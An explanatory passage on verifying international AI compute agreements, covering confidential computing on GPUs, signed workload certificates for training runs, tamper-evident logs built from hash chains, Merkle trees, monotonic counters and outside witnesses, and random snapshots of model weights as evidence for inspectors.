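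None of these modes covers a cluster of many racks or servers. The Verifier would receive thousands of separate reports and would still have to establish which machines worked on the same job. Those machines also exchange data over a network outside every TEE. Network cards normally speed this up by reading GPU memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that confidential mode blocks third-party devices from doing so. They added that NVIDIA might have to change this to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

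Ansari's April review rates TEEs as "requires R&D" for governance use on accelerators. A main reason was the single-GPU limit, which no longer applies. The rating still seems right for frontier training, which needs a TEE hundreds or thousands of times larger than a server. Ansari's other two reasons are that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and that the owner has to replace the hardware if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

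An operator could also train on chips from a company other than NVIDIA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Huawei and the British chipmaker Graphcore, along with NVIDIA, as firms that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing for AI chips. A Verifier would need the same details from each firm that NVIDIA publishes: how many chips fit in one TEE, what encrypts the links between them, and which CPUs the system requires.

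### What confidential mode costs

Confidential computing slows a GPU down because the system must encrypt all instructions and data that pass between the CPU and the GPU. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from NVIDIA, reports measurements of this slowdown. NVIDIA's engineers ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight language model, on a B300 server with an Intel host, with and without confidential mode. They varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (word fragments), with 1,024 tokens of output each time.

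Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with the short prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with the long ones. The average loss over all 14 combinations was about 3.9%, so the "98% of performance" in the article's subtitle is closer to the best case than to the typical one. Small units of work slow down most because encryption adds a fixed overhead to each instruction. NVIDIA had helped adapt the serving software to confidential mode, so an operator with older software might see larger losses. The test used a driver released on April 28, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

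These figures are for answering requests on one type of server. Training might lose less performance because it gives the GPU large amounts of work at a time. It might also lose more, because thousands of GPUs have to exchange encrypted updates. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection to the CPU directly, without the bounce buffer, if the CPU supports it, which should reduce the loss.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would regard a cost increase of 1–2% as a significant burden in ordinary circumstances. They put the threshold at 5% if a regulation required the increase, and 20% if there was support at a high level. By that standard, a loss of 3.9% is tolerable under a regulation but too much for most voluntary schemes. If the operator with 100,000 H100s lost 3.9% of its training speed, it would be like switching off 3,900 chips, which are worth $117 million at the price of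 $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use.

Confidential mode also hinders governance by disabling the H100's performance counters, which track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari describes these counters as the cheapest starting point for metering computation. NVIDIA switches them off because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A separate developer mode turns them back on, which brings back that risk. To meter confidential work, NVIDIA would have to let trusted firmware read the counters while hiding them from everyone else.

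### How a certificate describes a training run

A *workload certificate* is a signed statement that particular code ran on particular inputs and gave a particular result. To produce one, the operator needs an approved program, here called the *recorder*, inside the TEE. The process has five steps:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the recorder, and the Verifier attests the host and its GPUs.
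2. The recorder creates a signing key, which the attestation report ties to it.
3. The recorder hashes the training code, the settings, the data and the starting weights.
4. It runs the code on exactly those files and keeps track of the computation used.
5. It hashes the final weights and signs everything together.

The result is

certificate = Sign(recorder's key, H(code) || H(settings) || H(data) || H(starting weights) || H(final weights) || operations)

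Certificates like this could expose an operator that stopped a run below its limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and resumed it under another name. Suppose that recorders cover its whole fleet. With the hashes shortened to three digits, the certificates for the two jobs might contain:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 417 | 417 |
| Settings | 226 | 540 |
| Data | 652 | 093 |
| Starting weights | 160 | 318 |
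| Final weights | 318 | 774 |
| Operations | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Each job is below the limit, but job B started from weights 318, which job A produced. The final model therefore took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which breaks the promise. The Verifier can work this out without seeing the weights, code or data.

The operator could try to break the link by changing a single weight between the jobs. Job B's starting weights would then have a different hash, say 905, which appears in no earlier certificate. The Verifier should therefore insist that all starting weights have a known origin, which could be an earlier certificate, a published model, or random numbers that the recorder generated itself (as with weights 160 in job A). Converting weights to another file format also changes the hash, so honest operators would need certificates for conversions too.

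Today's TEEs could support such a certificate for a job on one server or, with Rubin, one rack. If the job ran on 12,500 servers, each recorder would also have to sign what it received from the others, and the Verifier would have to fit 12,500 certificates together.

Baker and colleagues say that a limited version of the workload certificate already exists as AICert, open-source software that Mithril Security published in 2023. Petrie and Aarne describe Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab, as working towards a credible record of how a model was trained. Both companies use attested software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators, which requires no new chips but depends on the security of the existing hardware.

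A certificate also identifies the data without describing its contents. The Verifier can tell from the hash 652 whether two jobs used the same dataset, but not whether that dataset contains, for example, instructions for making a pathogen. To find that out, somebody has to test the data or the finished model.

### Testing a model and tracking it into use

A developer may not want to give its model to an evaluator, and an evaluator may not want to give its questions to the developer, who could train the model to pass them. Confidential computing lets them test the model on the questions without revealing either to the other party. Each party encrypts its files so that only one agreed program, on attested hardware, can decrypt them. Both can read the program's code in advance. The program puts the questions to the model, and the hardware signs the result to show which program produced it. The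 UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

The developer must still ensure that the test does not leak its model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a few bits, such as a pass or a fail, and letting the evaluator's tests run the model but not read individual weights. Even 1,000 pass-or-fail results reveal at most 1,000 bits, whereas a trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion bits. The developer could also ask to see the tests, but that would make it easier to cheat on them.

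A successful test is of little use if the company then serves a different model to the public. Companies usually describe their models in documents called model cards, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. Common methods for identifying programs in a data centre do not help much either, because they authenticate the container a program runs in and not the container's contents.

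*Attested inference* would fill this gap. The TEE hashes the weights it loads, and the certificate ties each answer to those weights and to the user's input. If the hash matches that of the weights that passed the test, the Verifier knows the answer came from the tested model. The Verifier does not have to reproduce the answer, which helps because language models often answer the same question differently. The certificate should also include the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, because the same weights can behave very differently with another prompt.

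With NVIDIA's confidential mode, a model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the virtual machine has passed attestation. This check normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. It protects the owner's weights, but a user learns which model is running only if the software inside the virtual machine also reports a hash of the weights.

Inference services already have many of the necessary parts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, with evidence from four vendors, and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial production. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, although a second rater who checked a sample of seven agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The review separately considers whether the mechanisms withstand an adversary.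 They can work if the company or state running the model cooperates. None is adequate in the situation a treaty would have to deal with, where a highly capable state runs the model itself and might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it has deployed.

### Jobs without a certificate

A certificate shows that a declared job ran, but not that it was the only job. The operator might use 90,000 of its GPUs for permitted work and give the Verifier a genuine certificate for each of those jobs. On the other 10,000, it could switch confidential mode off and train a forbidden model in about five months at peak speed. The Verifier would not be able to detect this from the certificates.

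Baker and colleagues distinguish between records that are *authentic*, meaning that nobody has forged them, and records that are *comprehensive*, meaning that none are missing. Commercial confidential computing needs only authentic records, because a cloud customer cares only about its own jobs. The owner therefore chooses when to enable confidential mode.

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four parts:

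- confirming that declared models and outputs came about as claimed
- confirming that they have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test
- accounting for all the use of known data centres
- making sure that there are no hidden data centres

Ordinary certificates can deal with the declared work. The third part requires comprehensive records, and Baker and colleagues propose a way to get them.

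### A certificate for every job

The proposal would prevent the operator from avoiding the recorder. On much of today's hardware, the owner can turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues would remove this option, probably through a firmware update, so that approved system software would be present whenever the GPUs and their host CPUs were running. A counter on the chip could also count the clock cycles that pass without approved firmware. If an owner swapped the firmware for a week, the counter would show about a week of cycles without it.

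Whoever starts a job has to declare whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with the movement of data during the run. In training, for instance, the chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation called *all-reduce*, which involves the weights, and the weights are the cluster's main output at the end. If the declared "weights" are neither involved in all-reduce nor part of the final output, the declaration is probably false. The software can run these checks on the cluster itself or sign a log for the Verifier to check later. The Verifier can also run its own checks inside a TEE to hide them from the operator.

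The operator might still delete a certificate after the job. Baker and colleagues suggest four defences, which a Verifier could combine:

- *A stored count.* The chip permanently stores the number of certificates it has issued or started. Counting unfinished certificates matters because the operator could otherwise cut the power just before a job ended.
- *Continuous power.* The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory and shows that it has not restarted, for example by returning a password that the Verifier supplied at the last start-up.
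- *Compute accounting.* Each certificate includes the GPU-hours that the job used, and the total has to match what the fleet could have done.
- *Offline licensing.* The chip regularly sends off its certificates and loses some of its functions if no confirmation comes back in time.

Compute accounting leaves a lot of room for error in a large fleet. The operator's 100,000 H100s provide 876 million GPU-hours a year. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 88 million GPU-hours, or 10% of the total. If the Verifier accepts that the chips were idle or under repair 10% of the time, the operator can hide one run of that size every year. Baker and colleagues assume that the operator claims to have kept its chips running almost continuously. A less busy operator would have to prove that its idle chips really were idle, or rely on the stored count, which does not depend on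 how busy the chips are. The operator could also fit more computation into each declared hour by running its chips faster than their rated speed.

### Where the scheme could fail

Every chip in a cluster must take part in the scheme, because an operator could otherwise add chips without the recording software and use them to pass data or instructions that nobody logs. Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip require a certificate, signed by the Verifier, from every chip it connects to. Encryption would then prevent the operator from switching the connection to another device. This protects clusters the Verifier knows about, but it would not reveal an unknown data centre whose chips lack the software. Chips that could not run without a licence would cover this case too, if states could accept them.

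Disguised work seems to be the hardest problem. The operator could encode a model's weights in what looks like the output of a weather simulation, or have the cluster generate its own training data, leaving no outside dataset for the recorder to hash. The system software would have to recognise training in code that a skilled programmer had disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. A Verifier could make recognition much easier by allowing only a short list of approved training programs, but researchers change their training code constantly and would probably resist waiting for approval.

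The scheme also depends on secure boot. Manufacturers have tried before to prevent owners from disabling it, but several of their devices had flaws that owners could exploit. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips will prove robust. Security experts they interviewed often recommended dedicating a separate part of the chip to security, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs use a processor that also handles other tasks. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the company's confidential mode is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

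The iPhone's history gives some grounds for optimism. iPhone owners could often bypass secure boot in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated in years. But Apple achieved this over many generations of hardware, and against mostly hobbyists and small companies, not governments.

A mistake in an AI chip would be expensive to correct. Updates can repair some firmware, but the first code that runs at start-up is often in read-only memory, and a flaw there lasts as long as the chip. Replacing the operator's 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Partly for this reason, they also consider monitoring devices outside the chip, such as power sensors and taps on network cables. Engineers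 could design these devices purely for security, and a Verifier that found a flaw in one could replace it without replacing the GPU.

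## How can a device keep a log that its owner cannot erase or rewrite?

Between inspections, an accelerator's workload certificates and other records stay in memory inside the operator's building, and the operator can always destroy that memory. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), explain that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Cryptography can only ensure that somebody detects the deletion later. The practical aim is therefore a *tamper-evident* log, which the operator cannot damage without the Verifier finding out.

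An operator that wants to keep a training run out of the log could try any of the following:

| Failure | What the operator does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Changes an entry | Hash chain or tree with an authenticated head |
| Deletion | Removes an entry from the middle | Hash chain or tree with an authenticated head |
| Reordering | Swaps entries or blocks of entries | Hash chain or tree with an authenticated head |
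| Truncation | Removes the latest entries | Monotonic counter or outside witness |
| Rollback | Restores an old copy of the whole memory | Monotonic counter or outside witness |
| Suppression | Stops new entries from reaching the log | Regular "heartbeat" entries, and a chip that pauses when it can't log |
| Exhaustion | Fills the memory or wears it out | Rate limits, and deletion only after the Verifier has a copy |

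### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If eᵢ is the *i*-th entry, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ).

TPM registers use the same formula for measured boot. The newest hash, called the *head*, depends on every entry and their order. The toy hash from the measured-boot example (the remainder after division by 997) can illustrate this. Suppose the log contains the entries 120, 345, 678 and 901.

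| What the operator does | Entries | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120, 345, 678, 901 | 307 |
| Alters the second entry | 120, 200, 678, 901 | 996 |
| Deletes the second entry | 120, 678, 901 | 027 |
| Swaps the second and third | 120, 678, 345, 901 | 311 |
| Cuts off the last entry | 120, 345, 678 | 799 |

A Verifier that knows the head should be 307 can detect all of these changes. Without that knowledge, truncation is the hardest to detect, because 799 was the head before the module wrote the fourth entry.

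Computing a hash chain requires no secret, so an operator that can write to the memory could change the second entry to 200, recompute the later hashes and store 996 as the head. The module therefore has to authenticate the head with a key that the operator lacks. It can sign the head or compute a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key.

Long logs are often split into blocks, which an operator might also rearrange. *EmLog* (2017) describes an earlier TPM-based design that chains the entries within each block and then chains the blocks' root entries together, so moving a block breaks the second chain.

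### Keys that the module erases

An attacker who extracts the module's MAC key could rewrite the whole history with it. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a defence that they named *forward integrity*, and Schneier and Kelsey developed a similar one. The module changes its key after every entry:

tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

At the start, the module shares K₀ with a machine that the Verifier trusts. The module uses each key once, hashes it to get the next, and then erases it. Suppose an attacker breaks into the module after entry 500 and finds K₅₀₁. The attacker can compute K₅₀₂ and every later key, but can't recover K₅₀₀ because the hash function is one-way. The Verifier has K₀, so it can hash forward and check all 500 tags.

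Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key that depends on Kᵢ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can then give an inspector the decryption keys for only some types of entry. The hash chain covers the encrypted entries, so the inspector can check all of them without reading them. In AI governance, an inspector might read how much computation each job used but not the project names.

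Whoever holds K₀ can read the whole log and forge it. This is fine when the holder is a bank that issues electronic wallets, one of the uses Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. When the log is used between rival states, the module should instead sign the heads with a private key, so the Verifier can check the log but not forge it.

These schemes do not fully prevent truncation. *Accountability of Things* (2023) notes that they protect entries only up to the last time the device reported to the trusted party. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 could delete entries 401 to 500 and claim that the device lost power after entry 400. The attacker can't extend the shortened log, because K₄₀₁ no longer exists on the device, and can't forge the closing entry that Schneier and Kelsey require. But a real power failure would also leave a log with no closing entry, so a missing one doesn't prove tampering.

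The module must also be able to erase keys completely. Schneier and Kelsey assume it can do this in working memory. But a key that has to survive a power cut needs non-volatile memory, and flash storage often writes the new version of a file elsewhere and leaves the old one in place for some time. An attacker who finds an old key can rewrite every entry made since that key was in use.

### Merkle trees

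To check one old entry with a hash chain, the Verifier needs every hash between that entry and the head. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), reduce this work by arranging the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The device hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains:

leaf = H(0 || entry)

node = H(1 || left || right)

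The 0 and 1 prevent an operator from passing off a node as an entry. With the toy hash and the same four entries, the tree is:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Leaves | 120, 345, 678, 901 |
| Nodes | H(1120345) = 714 and H(1678901) = 950 |
| Head | H(1714950) = 110 |

To prove that 345 is the second entry, the device sends it with two hashes, 120 and 950. The Verifier computes 714 from 120 and 345, then 110 from 714 and 950, and compares the result with the signed head. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and 20 SHA-256 hashes are 640 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype used about 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

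A Verifier can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. When the log had two entries, its head was 714, which is now the hash of the left half of the tree. A Verifier that kept 714 needs only the hash 950 to compute the new head, 110, and confirm that the first two entries have not changed. Most other log sizes require more hashes, but the number grows slowly as the log gets longer. An inspector who visits once a year could leave with a single hash and use it the next year to check that every earlier entry is still there.

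If the operator restores an old copy of the log and adds different entries, the log splits into two branches. The operator can't then show that the current branch continues from a head on the abandoned one, but this reveals the split only if somebody kept the abandoned head. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist on frequent audits, because an operator that knows nobody will ever check a particular head can change the entries beneath it. They propose that the log's users pass each new head to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

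Merkle trees also let a device delete entries safely when memory runs short. Crosby and Wallach attach labels to the entries, combine the labels at each node, and include them in the hashes so that they cannot be changed unnoticed. If the label is "important", the device can delete a branch with no important entries, keep the branch's hash and label, and prove that it deleted nothing important. If the label is the amount of computation a job used, and each node stores the larger of the two values below it, the Verifier can request every job above a certain amount and confirm that none is missing.

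Such logs are already widely used. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on Merkle trees, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* documents Trillian, a program for running such logs.

### Why an old copy passes every check

Suppose the operator copies the module's flash memory on Monday, trains a forbidden model on Tuesday, then switches the machine off and restores Monday's copy. The restored log has a correct hash chain and a valid signature. The module cannot detect the change, because switching off cleared its working memory, restoring the copy overwrote Tuesday's record in flash, and the key in its fuses is the same on both days. Stronger cryptography would not help, since Monday's log is genuine but out of date.

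Chockler and Gotsman describe the same weakness in TEEs, which protect data only while a program is running. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), whose *CRISP* system is designed to protect stored data against rollback, warn that a cloud operator could read a customer's sensitive data and then roll back the audit log to hide the access.

The module needs at least one piece of information that survives a power cut and that the operator can't set back. A monotonic counter provides it. Each time the module saves its log, it stores

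record = Sign(key, hᵢ || *c*),

where *c* is one more than the counter's current value *C*, and then raises the counter to match. When the module restarts, it compares the two numbers. If Monday's record says 41,207 and the counter has reached 41,260, the operator has restored an old copy.

In CRISP, the program then refuses to run until someone restores the right data or starts again with an empty store and a new counter. On an AI chip, the Verifier should have to approve each new start with an empty store. Otherwise, the operator could erase the chip's history by deliberately triggering an alarm.

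### TPMs, replay-protected memory and fuses

A TPM can keep counters in its own non-volatile memory. Software can create a counter, read it and increase it, but not lower it. If the operator deletes a counter and creates another, the new one starts above the highest value that any counter on that TPM has reached.

Many flash storage devices have a small protected area called a *replay-protected memory block* (RPMB). The flash device and its host share a secret key, so the SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* expects manufacturers to use it mainly in products that pair a specific memory card with a specific host. One common purpose is to stop attackers from reinstalling old software. Prado, in *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*, explains how it works. With a secure module as the host, the steps are:

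1. At the factory, the manufacturer writes a 256-bit key into the flash device, which accepts a key only once. The module keeps a copy.
2. To save something, the module asks for the write counter, which might be 52.
3. It sends the data together with MAC(key, data || 52).
4. The flash device checks the MAC and the counter, stores the data and raises the counter to 53.

If the operator records this message and sends it again later, the flash device rejects it, because the counter is no longer 52. When the module reads data back, it sends a nonce, which the flash device includes in the MAC on its answer, so the operator cannot substitute an old answer. Anyone can read the protected area without the key, so the module has to encrypt anything secret.

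An RPMB holds at most 16 MB. The tool that Prado demonstrates writes 256-byte blocks, so the RPMB has room for 65,536 of them and would fill in about 45 days at one block a minute. The module should therefore keep only the signed record in the RPMB and put the log in ordinary flash memory, where the hash chain protects it.

A module can count with fuses by burning one for each increase, which nobody can reverse. A row of 256 fuses allows 256 increases, enough for 21 years at one a month but little more than four hours at one a minute. Fuses are therefore good for counting firmware versions, which change rarely, but not for counting log entries.

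Hartono and colleagues compared the limits and speeds of several counters, including the one Intel provided with its older SGX technology. The last two columns below follow from the counters' limits.

| Counter | Maximum increases | Time per increase | Life at one a minute | Life at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 2 years | 12 days |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | 7 months to 2.7 years | 3 to 16 days |
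| RPMB | 4.29 billion | About 20 ms | Over 8,000 years | 136 years |

A busy program can use up a counter even faster. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) achieved 13 increases a second with SGX's counter, a rate at which the counter would reach its limit in less than a day. *Speicher* (2019), a design for secure storage, warned that these counters wear out within a couple of days.

To reduce wear, CRISP raises the counter once per batch of updates. In a simple disk test, each increase covered 206 updates on average. A database with this protection ran at 83% of its normal speed. But the program continues before the counter is raised, so for up to about 40 milliseconds an attacker could still roll back the latest updates.

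A program can close this gap by waiting for the counter before it acts on an update, but waiting can make it much slower. In the disk test, waiting after just 1% of updates cut the speed to 31% of its level without waiting. In a more realistic test, with a service that issues certificates, waiting after 20% of updates made almost no difference, because the service wrote to the disk much less often. An AI chip should be more like the certificate service, since it could batch its routine entries and wait only when a job starts or ends.

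### How long the memory lasts

A counter's numerical limit may be much higher than the memory behind it can support. Flash cells wear out with use, and a good one is rated for about 100,000 writes. If the module updates the same cell every minute, the cell lasts

100,000 ÷ (60 × 24) ≈ 69 days.

If an operator installed 100,000 accelerators in the same week, their logs would all start to fail roughly ten weeks later. The usual solution is *wear levelling*, which spreads the writes over many cells. With 100 cells in rotation, the memory would last 19 years. Alternatively, the module could save its record once an hour, which would make a single cell last 11 years but leave up to an hour of entries unprotected.

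Magnetic memory, or *MRAM*, avoids most of this wear because it stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation in a very thin layer, and changing that direction does little damage. The figures in this table are typical ranges, and individual products vary widely.

| | Flash | One-time fuses | MRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Megabytes to terabytes | Usually a few kilobytes at most | Up to about 100 megabytes |
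| Writes per cell | 1,000 to 100,000 | One | A million to many billions |
| Usual place | A separate chip, or inside a secure module | On the processor itself | A separate chip, or inside a secure module |

Flash memory is very hard to build with the most advanced manufacturing processes, which are the ones used for AI accelerators. An accelerator's flash therefore usually sits on a separate chip, which an operator can remove, copy and put back. A separate secure module can use an older process and contain its own flash or MRAM, so the operator would have to open the module to copy that memory. However, a strong enough magnet can erase MRAM.

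A sensible design would keep the chip's permanent secret in fuses, the counter and the log's signed head in a small amount of durable memory inside the module, and the log itself in cheap flash outside. The operator could then copy or destroy the log, but couldn't pass off an old copy as current.

An operator might also wear out the memory on purpose by running thousands of tiny jobs. Hartono and colleagues offer a setting that limits how often the counter can increase. An RPMB counter would reach its limit in 2.7 years at full speed, but would last almost 14 years at one increase every 100 milliseconds. However, a slower rate makes entries wait longer for protection.

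An operator could also flood the log with junk entries until it is full. If the module then overwrites its oldest entries, the operator can use the junk to push out evidence. If the module stops recording instead, the operator can then train the forbidden model unrecorded. It seems safer for the module to delete entries only after the Verifier has signed a receipt for them, and to stop the accelerator if the memory fills up. An honest operator could avoid such a stop by regularly sending its entries to the Verifier.

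### When the power fails during a write

A power cut can leave a record half written. If the module had been overwriting its only copy, it would have no valid record left, and the Verifier could not tell the accident from sabotage. The module should therefore keep two storage slots and write each new record into the older one. It should raise the counter only after the new record is complete. When it restarts, it compares the number *c* in its newest valid record with the counter *C*:

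| When the power failed | What the module finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| While it was writing the record | The new record fails its check, and the old one has *c* = *C* | Discards the incomplete record |
| After the record, before the counter | *c* = *C* + 1 | Raises the counter and continues |
| After the counter | *c* = *C* | Continues |

If *c* is less than *C*, no power cut can explain it, and the module should report a rollback.

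CRISP is stricter. If it crashes after saving a record but before raising the counter, it will not restart without a fresh environment. That may be acceptable for a cloud service with spare copies, but in a fleet of 100,000 chips, ordinary power failures would cause many false alarms.

The more tolerant rule has a small weakness, because an operator who cuts the power just before the counter rises can restart with either the old record or the new one, and the module will accept both. The accelerator should therefore begin a job only after the counter has risen, so that an entry removed this way records a job that never ran. If the operator cuts the power near the end of a job, the log will show that the job started but not that it finished, and the Verifier can treat it as having run until the next entry.

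### Outside witnesses

A counter inside the module protects the log only as long as the module is intact. For stronger protection, the module can send its latest head to a server that the operator doesn't control. The server stores the head and returns a signed acknowledgement:

acknowledgement = Sign(server's key, chip identity || *i* || hᵢ)

The chip pauses until the acknowledgement arrives. After every restart, it sends the server a fresh nonce and requests the latest head. If the operator has restored Monday's log, its head won't match the server's.

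Schneier and Kelsey point out that a device with a fast, reliable and permanent connection could send away each entry immediately and would need none of their cryptography. Without such a connection, the designer has to decide how often the device reports. In a training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so one chip that waits for a server can delay all the others. A grace period, in which chips keep working before they report, would avoid this. But the operator's fleet can reach its limit in about 15 days at peak speed, so a one-day grace period could hide up to 7% of the limit each time. A one-hour grace period could hide only 0.3%, but any server failure longer than an hour would stop the entire fleet.

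Several machines can share the role of witness so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose five servers store the counter and the module needs confirmation from three of them. Any two groups of three share at least one server, so any three servers the module reads from will include at least one with the latest value. ROTE, a system from 2017, keeps counters in the memory of TEEs on several machines. Hartono and colleagues report that a four-server version takes 1–3 milliseconds to raise a counter and about 15 milliseconds to read one, with no limit on the number of increases. Nimble, a system from 2023, also keeps the latest state in TEEs on several machines, and it lets a cloud company replace those machines without losing the protection.

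ROTE is faster than a processor's own counter, but according to *Trust Management as a Service*, experts consider its protection less robust. An operator that owns all the servers could try to clear their memory by cutting their power at the same moment. Some of the servers should therefore belong to the Verifier or to a third party.

Another approach is to have a program's clients keep evidence of its latest state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports that its system was 96 to 2,063 times faster than a simulated SGX counter, which performed 12 operations a second. But the counter detects a rollback immediately, which a regulator may need if it wants to stop a training run in progress.

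Chips can also help protect one another's logs. In a scheme that Schneier and Kelsey call a *hash lattice*, devices exchange their current heads and record them in their own logs. An operator that broke open one accelerator and rewrote its log would then also have to change the logs of every chip that had recorded its head. This protects well against an attack on a few chips. It would not help if the operator switched off the whole fleet and restored every log to the same earlier point, because the restored logs would all agree. To detect that, at least one head must be stored outside the operator's control.

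The operator could publish that head. A single Merkle tree can cover the heads of all 100,000 chips, so one 32-byte hash a day would be enough, and it would reveal nothing about the jobs. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing in a newspaper for a similar purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, uses a blockchain. It also criticises Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud customers' logs with hashes but requires the customers to trust Amazon. That trust is reasonable unless Amazon is a party to the dispute, as the operator always is in AI governance.

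### Heartbeats

None of these methods can protect an entry that the module never wrote. An operator might cut the connection between the accelerator and its module for a day, or block messages to the witness, and later present a valid log with no entries for that day, the same log an idle chip would produce.

To tell the two apart, the module can add an entry at regular intervals even when nothing happens. With a *heartbeat* every ten minutes, three hours of silence would leave 18 missing entries. Each heartbeat should include a recent nonce from the witness:

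hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || "heartbeat" || time || nonce)

The nonces prevent the operator from producing such entries in advance. If the witness also records when each head arrives, the operator can't fill a gap afterwards.

The witness could handle the heartbeats. If each of the operator's 100,000 chips sent one every ten minutes, the witness would receive 167 a second. If each sent one every minute, it would receive 1,667 a second, slightly below the 1,750 events a second that Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled on a single processor core in 2009. Saving heartbeats wears out the chip's own flash memory, which is a tighter limit, so the module could send them to the witness every minute but save them only once an hour.

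A missing heartbeat shows that something interrupted the log, but it doesn't show the cause. The operator may have switched the chip off for repair, the network may have failed, or the operator may have been training a forbidden model. The gap is much easier to interpret if the accelerator can't run without its module, because the accelerator is then idle whenever the module is silent. Otherwise, the Verifier has to ask for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. As with missing attestation results, the two sides should agree in advance how many gaps are normal.

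### False entries

A secure log preserves what the module wrote, whether or not it was true. Schneier and Kelsey admit that once an attacker controls a device, it will record whatever the attacker wants, and that a careful attacker could even log a fake break-in hours after the real one. The operator may not need to break in if the module accepts the operator's own description of each job. If compromised firmware counts 3 × 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed ten times as many, the module will chain and sign the false number, the witness will acknowledge it, and every later inspection will confirm that nobody has changed it.

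## What should an AI chip record, and how would inspectors use the record?

A secure log is useless if its entries are false, so a chip should record something the operator can't easily invent. Shavit suggests the neural network's weights. Training changes them at every step, so the weights in a chip's memory at any moment result from all the training up to then. If the chip hashes them at random moments, the operator later has to explain each hash with a training run that could have produced it.

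### Taking a snapshot

The scheme works as follows:

1. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip and freezing it briefly.
2. The chip copies its shard of the weights, ω, to the host, which saves it in the operator's own storage.
3. The firmware computes the hash *h* = H(ω).
4. It writes *h* to non-volatile memory that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs *h*, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement.
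5. Later, the Verifier reads *h* and asks the operator to explain it.

Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, the chance of a snapshot interrupting any one cycle would be about 1 in 860 trillion.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew when one was due could load a permitted model's weights just beforehand and switch back afterwards. If a snapshot is equally likely at every cycle, the operator can't use the time since the last one to predict the next. A server could trigger the snapshots instead, but the operator might swap the weights before passing on the signal.

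The operator keeps the full snapshot because it is large and secret. If a shard contains 10 billion 16-bit weights, each snapshot takes 20 GB, while its hash takes 32 bytes. The operator can delete a snapshot but not its hash, and if the operator fails to produce the matching weights, the Verifier can treat that as a sign of guilt.

Snapshots also slow training. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the operator's 100,000 accelerators would take 10,000 a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. If all the chips work in step on one model, pausing one chip for a snapshot delays the whole run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the speed of an H100's PCIe link, which connects it to the host, at 128 GB a second. Sending a 20 GB shard would then take 0.16 seconds, and the pauses would take 1.8% of the training time. A chip with enough spare memory could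 make a local copy in about 13 milliseconds and send it while training continues, which would cut the loss to about 0.15%.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this kind of logging as medium and gives a timeline of one to five years. It says logging is probably worth attempting even on existing chips.

### How many chips to inspect

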